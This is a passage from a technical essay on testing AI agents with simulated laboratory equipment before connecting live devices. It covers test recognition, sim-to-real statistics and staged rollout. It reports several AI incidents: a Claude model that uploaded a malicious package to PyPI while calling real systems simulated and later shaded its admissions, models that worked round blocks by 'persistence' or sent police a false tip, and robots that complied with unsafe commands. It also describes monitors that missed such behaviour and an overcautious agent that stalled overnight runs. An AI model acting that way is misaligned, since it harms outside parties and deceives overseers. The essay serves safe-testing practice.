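Models are fairly good at spotting tests when asked to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The models did better on records of agents using tools than on chats, which is a concern for tests of tool-using agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro is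 now several generations old, and none of the material came from physical equipment.

### Too careful in the test, or too careless afterwards

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent loads a sample without checking the temperature in 20 percent of runs when it takes the heater for real, but in only 2 percent when it suspects a test. If it recognizes the mock in 80 percent of runs, the test will show this mistake in

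0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percent

of runs. On the real heater the rate will be 20 percent.

The opposite error happens after testing, when an agent mistakes a real device for a simulated one and skips precautions. A developer can easily cause this by writing "all devices in this session are simulated" in the agent's instructions and forgetting to remove the line before connecting the real heater.

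These errors need different remedies. A more realistic mock may reduce the first, but it doesn't help an agent recognize that a live device is live. It could even make the second error more likely, if agents come to expect simulations that look exactly like real equipment.

An agent can also be careless on a mock because it has correctly worked out that nothing can break. The developer then sees a failure that might not happen on real equipment. This is safer than a false pass, but it still makes the test hard to interpret.

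### Real systems that a model called simulated

The best evidence on the second error comes from computer security. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, they did.

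In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install code from, and fifteen outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

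Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, partly because of an experiment in which it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way during the incident. The model could recognize the evidence, but after hours of work on a plan that depended on the system being simulated, it explained the evidence away. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

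Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and let Mythos 5 continue from there. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs with stronger signs of a real system, compared with about 11 percent without them. But it still went beyond the exercise in about 45 percent of runs either way.

It worked much better to tell the model bluntly, in one line added to a tool's output, that the server was a live host on the public internet. In Anthropic's runs with that line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of which systems were in scope also helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

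These tests are strong evidence that a model can treat a real system as simulated for hours, but weaker evidence about how often that would happen with a laboratory heater. The instructions called for an attack and wrongly described the environment, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and no physical equipment was involved. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

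Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it attacked was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Similarly, a laboratory agent on a network with two devices called "heater" could turn on the wrong one even if it knew that both were real.

### What the October 2026 report adds

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder incidents, in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in unintended ways. It sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or fee, and using link shorteners to get around a limit on a web tool. Anthropic describes the harm as minimal.

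The report is often relevant to mock-first testing, but it says little about agents mistaking real systems for simulated ones. According to a Korean-language summary from PyTorchKR (2026), a community of software developers, Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. In one pattern, a practice form would not open, so the model used a real one.

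In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. According to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The word "example" may have made a real form seem like practice, but the gap in the instructions explains the tip just as well.

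Persistence is itself a serious problem for mock-first testing. Suppose a developer makes a mock pump return errors to see how the agent copes, while a real pump is reachable on the same network. Injected faults like these are the kind of obstacle that led Claude to look for another way, so a persistent agent may switch to the real pump and finish the job.

The surest protection is to run mock tests on a network from which the agent can't reach any live device. Anthropic responded to its own cases by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked. A partly simulated set-up is risky even when testers connect it to the internet deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a simulated network to attack and left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions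 that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### The same instructions on simulated and real robots

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compares how models behave when controlling a real two-armed robot and a simulated copy of it. None of those incidents included such a comparison. The models had the same control interface in both settings and received five unsafe instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, or stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll.

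When six models controlled the position of the robot's grippers, they refused 19 percent of the time in simulation and 18 percent in 612 real trials. Three models also controlled the angles of the robot's joints directly, and when they did, they refused 31 percent of the time in simulation and 41 percent in 252 real trials.

The simulated figures come from five runs of each model on each task, or about 150 runs for gripper control and 75 for joint control. Even if the runs were independent, the difference between simulated and real rates would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points for gripper control and 12 for joint control. The results are evidence against a large overall change in refusals with gripper control, but the 10-point difference with joint control could be due to chance.

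The difference between simulation and the real robot doesn't seem to be entirely chance. With joint control on the real robot, GPT-6 Astra refused in half of its attempts to put a screwdriver in a toaster because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model raised this concern in simulation when it was moving the robot directly. A simulated toaster has no plug unless someone has added one, so the model may have been responding to what it saw rather than to a belief about whether the scene was real.

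This is the best direct comparison of agents' conduct on simulated and physical equipment, but it doesn't settle whether recognizing a test affects their behavior, because Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the models suspected one. The physical trials were tests too, and a knife, a loaf and a doll laid out on a table look staged whether or not the table is real. If the models recognized both versions as tests, their refusal rates would match even though they might behave differently in a kitchen. Sun and colleagues note that such awareness would raise refusals, so agents could refuse less often in real use.

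The comparison also covers only refusals. It does not show whether an agent takes as many readings, waits as long or checks its work as carefully on simulated equipment as on real equipment, and these behaviors matter more for most laboratory tasks.

Other robot studies add little on this point. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested three models on 36 risky tasks in simulation and saw no refusals. They then ran five tasks once each on a real arm to check that unsafe behaviour also occurred there. Because the simulated refusal rate was zero, the comparison could not have revealed an agent that was more cautious in simulation than on the real arm.

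### Asking an agent is not a test

Robot studies show that describing the equipment to an agent and asking what it would do can produce misleading answers, though this would be much easier than testing the agent.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm and tested it five times on each of three hazardous household instructions: put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter, and a knife in a toy basket. The model never refused. It attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four, three of them with the vitamins. The other 11 failed because the arm was hard to control.

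In a separate conversation, Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It answered no all 15 times and named the danger each time. It also agreed to all 15 harmless versions of the tasks, so it wasn't refusing everything.

The model could therefore recognize the hazards, but it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps while moving the arm. It was instructed to work toward the user's goal, told that a scorer would judge success, and given a way to give up only if the goal was impossible. Only the question put to it afterwards prompted it to consider whether the goal was a good one, so the wording may explain much of the difference between its answers and its actions. With 15 trials, the true refusal rate while acting could be as high as 20 percent, still far below the 100 percent its answers suggest.

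Sun and colleagues found the same gap across seven models in simulation. The models refused 73 percent of requests when asked for step-by-step instructions in text, 25 percent when asked to write a program for the robot, and 18 to 19 percent when asked to command its movements directly. Telling the models what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate with gripper control, which was 19 percent without that information and 18 percent with it.

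Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different explanation in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, and the models nearly always behaved well when the situation was only described. When the models controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home.

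In both comparisons, the models behaved worse in simulation than in conversation. A mock that makes the agent act is therefore a much better test than an interview, even if the agent recognizes the mock. An agent's answer about whether it thinks a device is real may also be unreliable. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when told that the operators would not read them.

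### Making a mock harder to recognize

The easiest improvement is to remove wording that identifies the mock. The tool can be called `set_temperature` and the device "heater-3", with no "mock" or "test" in their names, descriptions, addresses or error messages. If the agent can run commands on the computer, it may also find the mock's source code, so the mock should run on a separate machine.

Tool descriptions, safety instructions and approval steps should also be the same in both settings. Otherwise, a change in behaviour could come from a differently worded tool rather than from whether the equipment is real. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the software used by Grover and by Sun and colleagues, which gives the model a standard interface to each robot, physical or simulated. Differences in approval are easy to overlook. If a mock approves every command immediately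 but a person takes two minutes to approve each command on the real heater, the agent may bundle several changes into one request, which no test on the mock would have shown.

Simulating realistic noise takes more work. A developer can hold the real heater at 60 degrees for ten minutes, record the readings, and add variations of the same size to the simulated ones. This is worthwhile even if the agent never considers whether it is being tested, because it shows whether the agent overreacts to a single odd reading.

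Realistic delays give up the simulator's speed, which is one of its main advantages. Without them, an agent that can read the computer's clock will detect that nine minutes of heating took no time at all. One compromise is to run most tests fast and a final set at normal speed. Sixty heating runs would take nine hours one after another, but a simulator, unlike the real heater, can run many copies at once.

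Making a mock more realistic doesn't guarantee that the agent will believe it is real. One of Anthropic's research models reached the actual internet, spent a long time checking whether it was real, and concluded that it was a full replica, so a little noise on a temperature reading may not convince an agent either. Realism also doesn't necessarily change how an agent behaves, as the edited records of the Mythos 5 incident showed.

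Developers can test whether their own agent behaves differently when it recognizes a simulation by changing only what they tell it. They could run the same heating task on the same simulator with no label, with a note that the heater is simulated, and with a note that it is live. If the agent checks the temperature equally often in all three conditions, its beliefs about the heater probably don't affect that behaviour much. About 60 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference between skipping the check in 10 percent of runs and skipping it in 30 percent. The note that the heater is live would be false, so this experiment belongs on an isolated computer where no operator could act on the note.

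A developer can check for differences by giving the agent the same harmless tasks on simulated equipment and, under supervision, on real equipment. The developer then compares whether the agent succeeds, how many readings it takes, how long it waits, and when it asks for help. The agent may behave better if it notices the supervision, so records from later routine use are also valuable.

Runs on real equipment need a person ready to stop the machine. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports 33 trials of GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms. The researchers kept these results although a safety stop prevented them from completing the official test. Leet and colleagues report that the model's unsafe actions had damaged hardware. A model can damage equipment it has correctly identified as real if it controls that equipment badly, so the damage does not show that GPT-6 Astra mistook the robots for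 simulated ones.

### Hiding the simulation from the agent but not from people

If a mock is realistic enough that an agent can't recognize it, people nearby may also mistake it for real equipment. An operator who sees "target set to 60 °C" on a screen may think the real block is hot when it is cold. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because someone who believes an agent is practising on a mock may reach into a real machine that is about to move.

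A mark on each result, like the one plr-mcp adds, helps to prevent such mistakes, but an agent that sees the mark can tell it is being tested. This is a problem only if people and the agent have to read the same text. The application that contains the model can keep the mark in the operator's display and the permanent log but remove it from the model's copy. It can also add "simulated" to the agent's final report once the model has written it. A coloured light on the real machine can show people nearby that it is live, provided the agent's cameras show the light in both the real and simulated settings or in neither.

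Developers have good reason to tell an agent plainly when equipment is live. In Anthropic's experiment, the one unambiguous line had far more effect than realistic details. But if live tools always carry such a line, the agent may take its absence as a sign that a tool is a mock. Developers could avoid this by omitting the line in both settings and telling the agent to treat every device as live, but they would lose their strongest warning. For equipment that can injure someone, keeping that warning probably matters more than perfectly matching the test to live use.

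An agent should not be able to influence whether the system treats a device as live, whatever the agent is told. Anthropic found that one set of its automatic monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A release gate should read whether the device is live from a setting the agent cannot change, and apply the same limits even if the agent argues convincingly that the heater is a mock.

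## Measuring the gap between simulated and real results

A developer whose agent has done well in simulation needs to know how well it will work on the real machine. Developers can measure the sim-to-real gap in several ways, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Averages, rankings and passes that hold

Suppose a developer chooses 100 sets of starting conditions for the heating task, with different room temperatures and sample volumes. For each set, the agent does the task once in simulation and once on the real heater, and the judge scores every run correctly. The results might look like this.

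| | Passes on the real heater | Fails on the real heater |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 72 | 18 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 4 |

The agent passes 90 of 100 runs in simulation and 78 of 100 on the heater, so its average success rate differs by 12 percentage points. Of the 90 runs that passed in simulation, 72 also passed on the heater, which gives a carry-over rate of 80 percent. Measuring agreement in ranking requires several agents, because it compares their order in simulation with their order on the real heater.

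The carry-over rate is the most important measure for a release. By then the developer has already chosen a program, usually because it passed in simulation, and needs to know whether it will also pass on real hardware. Rankings are enough for choosing between two language models, and the difference in averages helps forecast a score.

The carry-over rate can be no better than chance even when the other measures look excellent. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of runs both in simulation and on the heater, but the conditions that cause failures in simulation are unrelated to those that cause them on the heater. A run then has an 80 percent chance of passing on the heater whether it passed or failed in simulation.

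### Rankings

Most published comparisons are about how controllers rank, because robotics laboratories often have several and want to know which is best. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER and an influential way to score a simulator's rankings.

The usual measure before then was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones. It ignores the size of the gap, so a simulator that reported half of every real success rate would still get 1. The correlation can also be unstable when the controllers have similar real success rates, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out.

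The newer measure, mean maximum rank violation, gives more weight to ranking mistakes between controllers whose real success rates are further apart. A controller's violation is the largest difference in real success between it and any controller that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The measure is the average of these violations over all controllers. Suppose three agents succeed on the real heater 80, 60 and 55 percent of the time. A simulator that swaps only the agents at 60 and 55 has violations of 0, 5 and 5 points, which average 3.3. One that swaps only the agents at 80 and 60 has violations of 20, 20 and 0, which average 13.3. An ordinary rank correlation would give both simulators the same score.

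SIMPLER's rankings of neural networks that control robots matched the real rankings, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. In a later test, *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER sometimes matched real results well, such as in opening a drawer, but that its reliability depended on the controller. One controller, Open-π0, did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation but often succeeded at the same task in reality.

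Results from recent simulators that learn from video have correlated very highly with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight controllers, and a rank correlation of 0.970. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.002. In that test, the simulator received the first image of each session and the sequence of actions the controller had already chosen, and predicted what would happen. The test therefore did not measure how a controller would respond to simulated images.

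These are good results for choosing a controller. But each controller contributes only one point to the correlation, its average over many runs, so even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show how often the result of an individual simulated run carries over to hardware.

### Differences in average success

Simulators can underestimate or overestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points below real success, although the simulator preserved the comparison between controllers. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), simulated success was 9 to 31 points above real success, and 20 points above it for the one agent tested. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, which fits its own results but not those in *DREAM*.

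*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real results without giving numbers. The researchers tested language models on simulated robots for Anthropic, then repeated one task on a physical Go2, a four-legged robot. Starting about 25 feet from a table marked with a blue X and facing away from it, the robot had to walk to within a metre of the table. The researchers could not run many real trials, but they describe the results as generally in line with simulation. The most common failure in both settings was stopping too far from the table.

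In a real building, Grok 4.1 Fast walked the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. A simulated room without reflective glass cannot produce that mistake.

Some simulated results could not carry over to real robots. When models controlled a legged robot's joints directly, the simulator paused while the models computed each command. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control would require about 83 commands a second, but the models produced 0.2 to 0.4. A pass in these tests shows what a much faster model might achieve.

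### Evidence on the carry-over rate

Researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation transfers to real hardware, according to Li and colleagues' survey of agents that program physical equipment. *SO-101 Bench* comes closest to measuring this, because it paired its simulated and real runs. The outcomes agreed in 56 to 91 percent of pairs, depending on the controller. Of the pairs that disagreed, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot.

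An agreement rate counts runs that fail in both simulation and reality, so it doesn't show the carry-over rate, which is the share of simulated successes that also succeed on the real robot. A controller that almost always fails can agree with its simulation 90 percent of the time even if none of its few simulated successes carry over. A controller called GR00T N1.7 put an object in a bin in all 9 simulated runs but only 3 of the 9 real ones, so its carry-over rate was one third. Much of the trouble with bin tasks came from one wrong value in the simulation, the bin's weight. The real plastic bin was far lighter, so the robot could more easily knock it out of place.

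*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested release-ready programs that a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for eight tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl or sweeping a block into a dustpan. For each task, the researchers rebuilt the real scene in simulation from one demonstration by a person steering the robot. The agent developed its program in that simulation, and the program then ran unchanged on the robot. With ten trials per task in each setting, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

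The difference is 12.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 24 points if the trials were independent. Part of the difference may arise because the agent had developed the programs in the same simulated scenes and could have fitted them to those scenes' details.

These totals do not determine the carry-over rate. Suppose each simulated trial had a real counterpart with the same starting conditions. At best, all 62 real successes would be among the 72 simulated ones, which gives 62/72, or 86 percent. At worst, the 8 simulated failures would all have succeeded on the robot. Only 54 real successes would then be left among the 72, which gives 75 percent. In general, if a share s of runs succeeds in simulation and a smaller share r succeeds for real, the carry-over rate lies between

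(s + r − 1) / s and r / s

or between zero and r / s if s + r is less than 1.

The results for separate tasks narrow the overall range only slightly, to 76–86 percent, but they show which tasks cause the uncertainty. In six tasks, every simulated trial succeeded, so the carry-over rate is the real success rate, 52 out of 60. The sweeping program succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated trials and 4 of 10 real ones. Those 4 real successes could all correspond to trials that succeeded in simulation or all to trials that failed in simulation, so the program's carry-over rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

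The 18 real failures also suggest what the simulated scenes lacked. Six began with perception, for example when reflections kept the program from finding an object. Eight occurred during physical contact, mostly when the brush lost the block or the block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. In the other four, sensing errors made the program start its next step too early or too late.

In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulated copies of real workspaces, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the robot. With only ten tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the real-world success rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. The agent could also look again, retry and change its approach on the robot, and a program that can't do so might do worse.

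*Agentic RSR* compares its 80 percent with 51 percent for an older method, Code as Policies. The 51 percent is the average real success rate (25.6 percent) divided by the average simulated success rate (50.0 percent), so it would be the same even if the tasks that succeeded on the robot had failed in simulation.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A developer who can afford only a few real trials can use them to correct the average of many simulated runs. Let Y be the real result under one set of conditions, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let f be the simulated result under the same conditions. Averaged over all the conditions that the agent will meet,

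average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

This is true for any simulator, because f cancels out. Simulated runs are cheap, so the developer can estimate the average of f from a large number of them, N. Estimating the average of Y − f takes real trials, but a small number of pairs, n, may be enough. The estimate is

(sum of f over N simulated runs) / N + (sum of Y − f over n pairs) / n

In words, it is the simulated average plus the average real-minus-simulated difference. If the developer draws both sets of conditions at random from those the agent will meet, the estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator. A bad simulator only makes it less precise. If the N runs are separate from the n pairs, the variance is

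Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

compared with Var(Y) / n for n real trials alone.

Suppose the agent passes 860 of 1,000 simulated heating runs. The developer also runs 20 pairs, each with one simulated run and one real run. Both runs pass in 15 pairs, only the simulated run passes in 3, and both fail in 2. The average difference, real minus simulated, is −3/20, or −0.15, so the estimated real success rate is 0.86 − 0.15 = 0.71. The 20 real trials alone would give 0.75. The corrected estimate is lower because the 20 pairs happened to have slightly easier conditions than the larger set. The agent passed 90 percent of them in simulation, compared with 86 percent of the larger set.

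The variance of f is 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.12, and the variance of Y − f is 0.15 − 0.15², or 0.1275. The variance of the estimate is therefore

0.12 / 1,000 + 0.1275 / 20 = 0.0065

This gives a standard error of 8 points and an approximate 95 percent interval of 55 to 87 percent. With the 20 real trials alone, the variance is 0.1875 / 20 = 0.0094 and the interval is 56 to 94 percent. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without the simulator would take about 29 real trials, so using the simulator saves about nine real trials.

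The saving disappears if the simulated and real failures happen under different conditions. Suppose both runs pass in 13 pairs, only the simulated run passes in 5, and only the real run passes in 2. The totals are still 18 simulated and 15 real passes, but the variance of Y − f rises to 0.33, which is more than the variance of Y. The 20 pairs then give about as much precision as 11 real trials, so the developer would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator and using the 20 real runs alone.

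With plenty of simulated runs, the method therefore needs fewer real trials when Var(Y − f) is less than Var(Y). If simulated and real results have equal variance, the correlation between paired runs must be above 0.5. A correlation of 0.98 between controllers' averages doesn't guarantee this, because individual runs may be less correlated. More simulation cannot make up for a poor match. In the first example, increasing the simulated runs from 1,000 to a million would reduce the standard error only from 8.1 to 8.0 points.

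### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses this idea to compute confidence intervals that remain valid with few trials. They tested it on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects and moved them to a plate or box. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects from photographs and took up to 2,100 more simulated objects from an existing collection. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. One controller was a network trained only to move a tomato to a plate, and the other was π0, a general-purpose network that they had trained further on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs.

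| Controller | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato network | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The simple variance formula predicts a saving of more than 40 percent for the tomato network. The actual saving is smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals are more conservative than the normal approximation in the heater example.

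π0 averaged 0.98 on the real robot from the three easier positions, which left the simulator almost no variation to predict. This is discouraging for release decisions, because a program that is ready for release should also succeed nearly every time.

Two runs from the same starting position can end differently, so to get good correlations, Badithela and colleagues compared each real run with the average of 20 simulated runs that started within a 2-centimetre square. Their extra simulated objects may also differ from the real ones. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The difference could be chance, but if the extra objects are harder than those the robot will handle, the corrected estimate will be too low.

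Pairs can also go out of date. Li and colleagues cite a laboratory where a controller succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganized the room, it failed all 8 trials from the same starting conditions. The developer of the heating agent should therefore run new pairs after moving the heater or replacing its sensor.

### Using real trials to improve the simulator

Real trials can also show what to change in a simulator. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent developed a set of robot functions in a rough simulation of the workspace, then adapted them with five real trials per task. After each trial, the system reran the program in simulation. If the simulated run behaved differently from the real one, the agent adjusted the simulator and tried again. It then wrote several repairs to its functions, tested them in the corrected simulator, and chose one for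 the next real trial.

The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time. The agent's final functions then succeeded in 26 of 30 new real trials: 10 of 10 at putting plates in a tote, 8 of 10 at folding a towel, and 8 of 10 at scanning barcodes. The best of four other methods succeeded in 3 of 30.

To see how much the corrected simulator contributed, Hu and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a different simulator in place of the robot. On barcode tasks, the functions almost always failed there at first, despite the earlier development in simulation. Five trials with simulated screening of repairs raised success to 85 percent, compared with 58 percent without the screening.

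More than one correction may fit the same real trial. In the first section, a draught made the real heater level off at 57.5 degrees instead of 80. A weak heating element that delivered 37.5 watts instead of 60 would produce the same final temperature. The two corrections differ in the first second, when the block would warm by 0.12 degrees with the draught but only 0.075 with the weak element. The developer should therefore compare the whole temperature curve before choosing a correction.

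Once a developer has adjusted a simulator to match a set of trials, those trials cannot show how accurate it has become. Measuring the remaining gap requires new trials, each run both in the simulator and on the real hardware.

### Varying what the developer doesn't know

Some properties of the real machine are hard to measure, or vary from day to day, so the developer can run the agent in simulation with a range of values. SimEX's agent varied objects' mass, friction and placement as it looked for weaknesses in its functions. The agent in *Agentic RSR* finished its simulated development by working with varied object positions, camera calibration and robot movements. Simulating the bin task with a range of bin weights might have exposed GR00T's problem before any real trial.

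In a room at 20 degrees, an agent that waits for the heater to reach 60 degrees will wait forever if the block loses more than 1.5 watts per degree. This happens in about 30 percent of runs if the simulator picks the heat loss at random between 0.8 and 1.8 watts per degree, and never if the range is 0.8 to 1.4.

Neither result predicts how the real heater will behave, because the developer chose the ranges. The limit of 1.5 is more useful, since the developer can measure the real heat loss and see how close it is to that limit. Varying the heat loss will not reveal a problem like the reflection in the glass door.

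### Rare and severe failures

These methods work best for failures common enough to show up in a few dozen real trials. Suppose the agent occasionally overheats a flammable sample. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3,000 real trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If each trial takes 40 minutes, including cooling, that is 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of continuous running. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 in total. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially safe, because a laboratory that ran the procedure 20 times a day could expect an overheated sample about every 50 days.

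A million simulated runs without overheating would not reduce the number of real trials needed. If the developer adds 100 pairs and neither run overheats in any of them, the correction formula gives a failure rate of zero with a variance of zero. This is because it estimates the variance from differences between the paired results, and there are none. A kind of overheating that the simulator cannot produce could still occur in as many as 3 percent of real runs.

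Simulation is more helpful when the developer knows what could cause the failure. Suppose the temperature sensor sticks once in 2,000 runs, according to records from similar heaters, and the agent overheats the sample in 10 percent of simulated runs with a stuck sensor. The estimated rate of overheating from this cause is then 1 in 20,000. A few hundred simulated runs are enough to estimate the 10 percent, while the developer might need thousands of runs on the real heater to see one stuck sensor. The estimate depends on how well the simulator represents a stuck sensor, and it leaves out causes nobody has thought of.

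## Connecting the live device in stages

A developer can learn some facts about a machine only from the machine itself. Connecting the device in stages lets the developer test one or two new facts at a time, while the worst possible outcome is still mild. If the agent had full control of the live heater from the start, a failure would have many possible causes and might do damage.

| Stage | What happens with the heater | New fact tested |
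|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The agent heats a simulated block | Whether its plan works when heating takes time |
| Connection without motion | A script sends commands to the real controller, with the heating element unplugged | Whether the real interface answers as the mock did |
| Read-only access | The agent reads the live temperature but can't write | Whether it finds the right reading and copes with real noise |
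| Harmless sample or low power | The agent heats an empty block to 30 degrees | Whether its commands have the intended physical effect |
| Supervised writes | The agent runs the real procedure while a person approves commands and can cut the power | Whether its choices are sound when the sample matters |
| Autonomy within limits | The agent works overnight and can't set more than 60 degrees | Whether the system copes when nobody is watching |

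### Before the agent can change anything

A simulator can use current data from the machine before the agent controls it. *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (2026) describes a workflow that does this for neutral-atom quantum computers. It simulates an experiment once without noise and forty times with noise, using noise levels just fetched from the device. The forty runs give a range in which the real result should fall. Before submitting the job, the workflow can run a short calibration on the hardware and update both the experiment and the noise model. A live result outside the range then suggests that the simulator is missing something.

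The next stage connects the real electronics but leaves out whatever they normally act on. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this at the University of Maryland, on equipment that traps ions (electrically charged atoms) and manipulates them with lasers. Their software swept through frequencies, digital signals and radio-frequency outputs on the live hardware, without using any ions for feedback. The test showed that software developed in one laboratory worked with another's electronics, but not that the agent could calibrate the second experiment, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

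Read-only access is the first stage in which the agent itself uses the live system. Osprey, a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, connects agents to particle accelerators and similar facilities. Its tutorial *Part 3* describes separate network gateways for reading and writing, and suggests "What is the beam current?" as the first question to ask the live system.

This stage can catch wrong names that Osprey's mock would miss. The mock accepts any channel name and makes up a value from the words in it. A name containing "temp" starts at 25 degrees, and a name with no recognized words starts at 100. If an agent misspells a channel, the mock returns a believable number, but the live system has no such channel to read. However, reading can cause harm, since some devices clear an alarm once software has read it. The developer should check the manual first.

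### First writes and limited autonomy

A harmless sample limits the damage from a mistake, but it may lack the property that causes problems with the real one. Genentech had Claude tune a pipetting robot's flow rate for water and for a protein solution, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary by the technology company noze of accounts from the standard's first users. Claude settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution. A procedure tested only with water could have run about fourteen times too fast for the protein solution, which foams. Testing the heater empty has the same problem, because an empty block warms faster than one holding a rack of full tubes.

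For supervised writes, a robotics laboratory at the University of Illinois requires anyone running new code to watch the robot carefully with a hand on the emergency-stop button. An agent that writes a fresh script for each task runs new code every time, so taken literally, this rule would require a person to watch it constantly. Moving to the last stage requires something that can check each new script in the person's place.

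QuEra, a quantum computing company, let Claude work overnight on a script to restore a live laser's exact frequency after a disturbance. Over hundreds of cycles, fresh copies of Claude proposed a change to the script, wrote it, ran it on the laser and studied the log. The agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before steps it considered slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was too bold. A developer can avoid most of the lost time by deciding in advance which actions need no confirmation.

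QuEra also removed the agent from the final stage, where the finished script ran without a language model and recovered the laser from 695 of 700 randomized disturbances. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 0.2 to 1.7 percent. A fixed script is easier to test than an agent because it doesn't change between testing and use, but it can handle only the situations its author foresaw.

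A system that has reached the last stage may have to return to an earlier one. New firmware in the heater could change its replies, so the developer should repeat the connection stage. A new language model doesn't change the interface but may make different choices, so the developer should repeat the supervised writes.

### One token for each script

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues at Duke University shows one way to replace the person watching each new script. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own programs to calibrate a trap holding two ions. Each program went through these steps:

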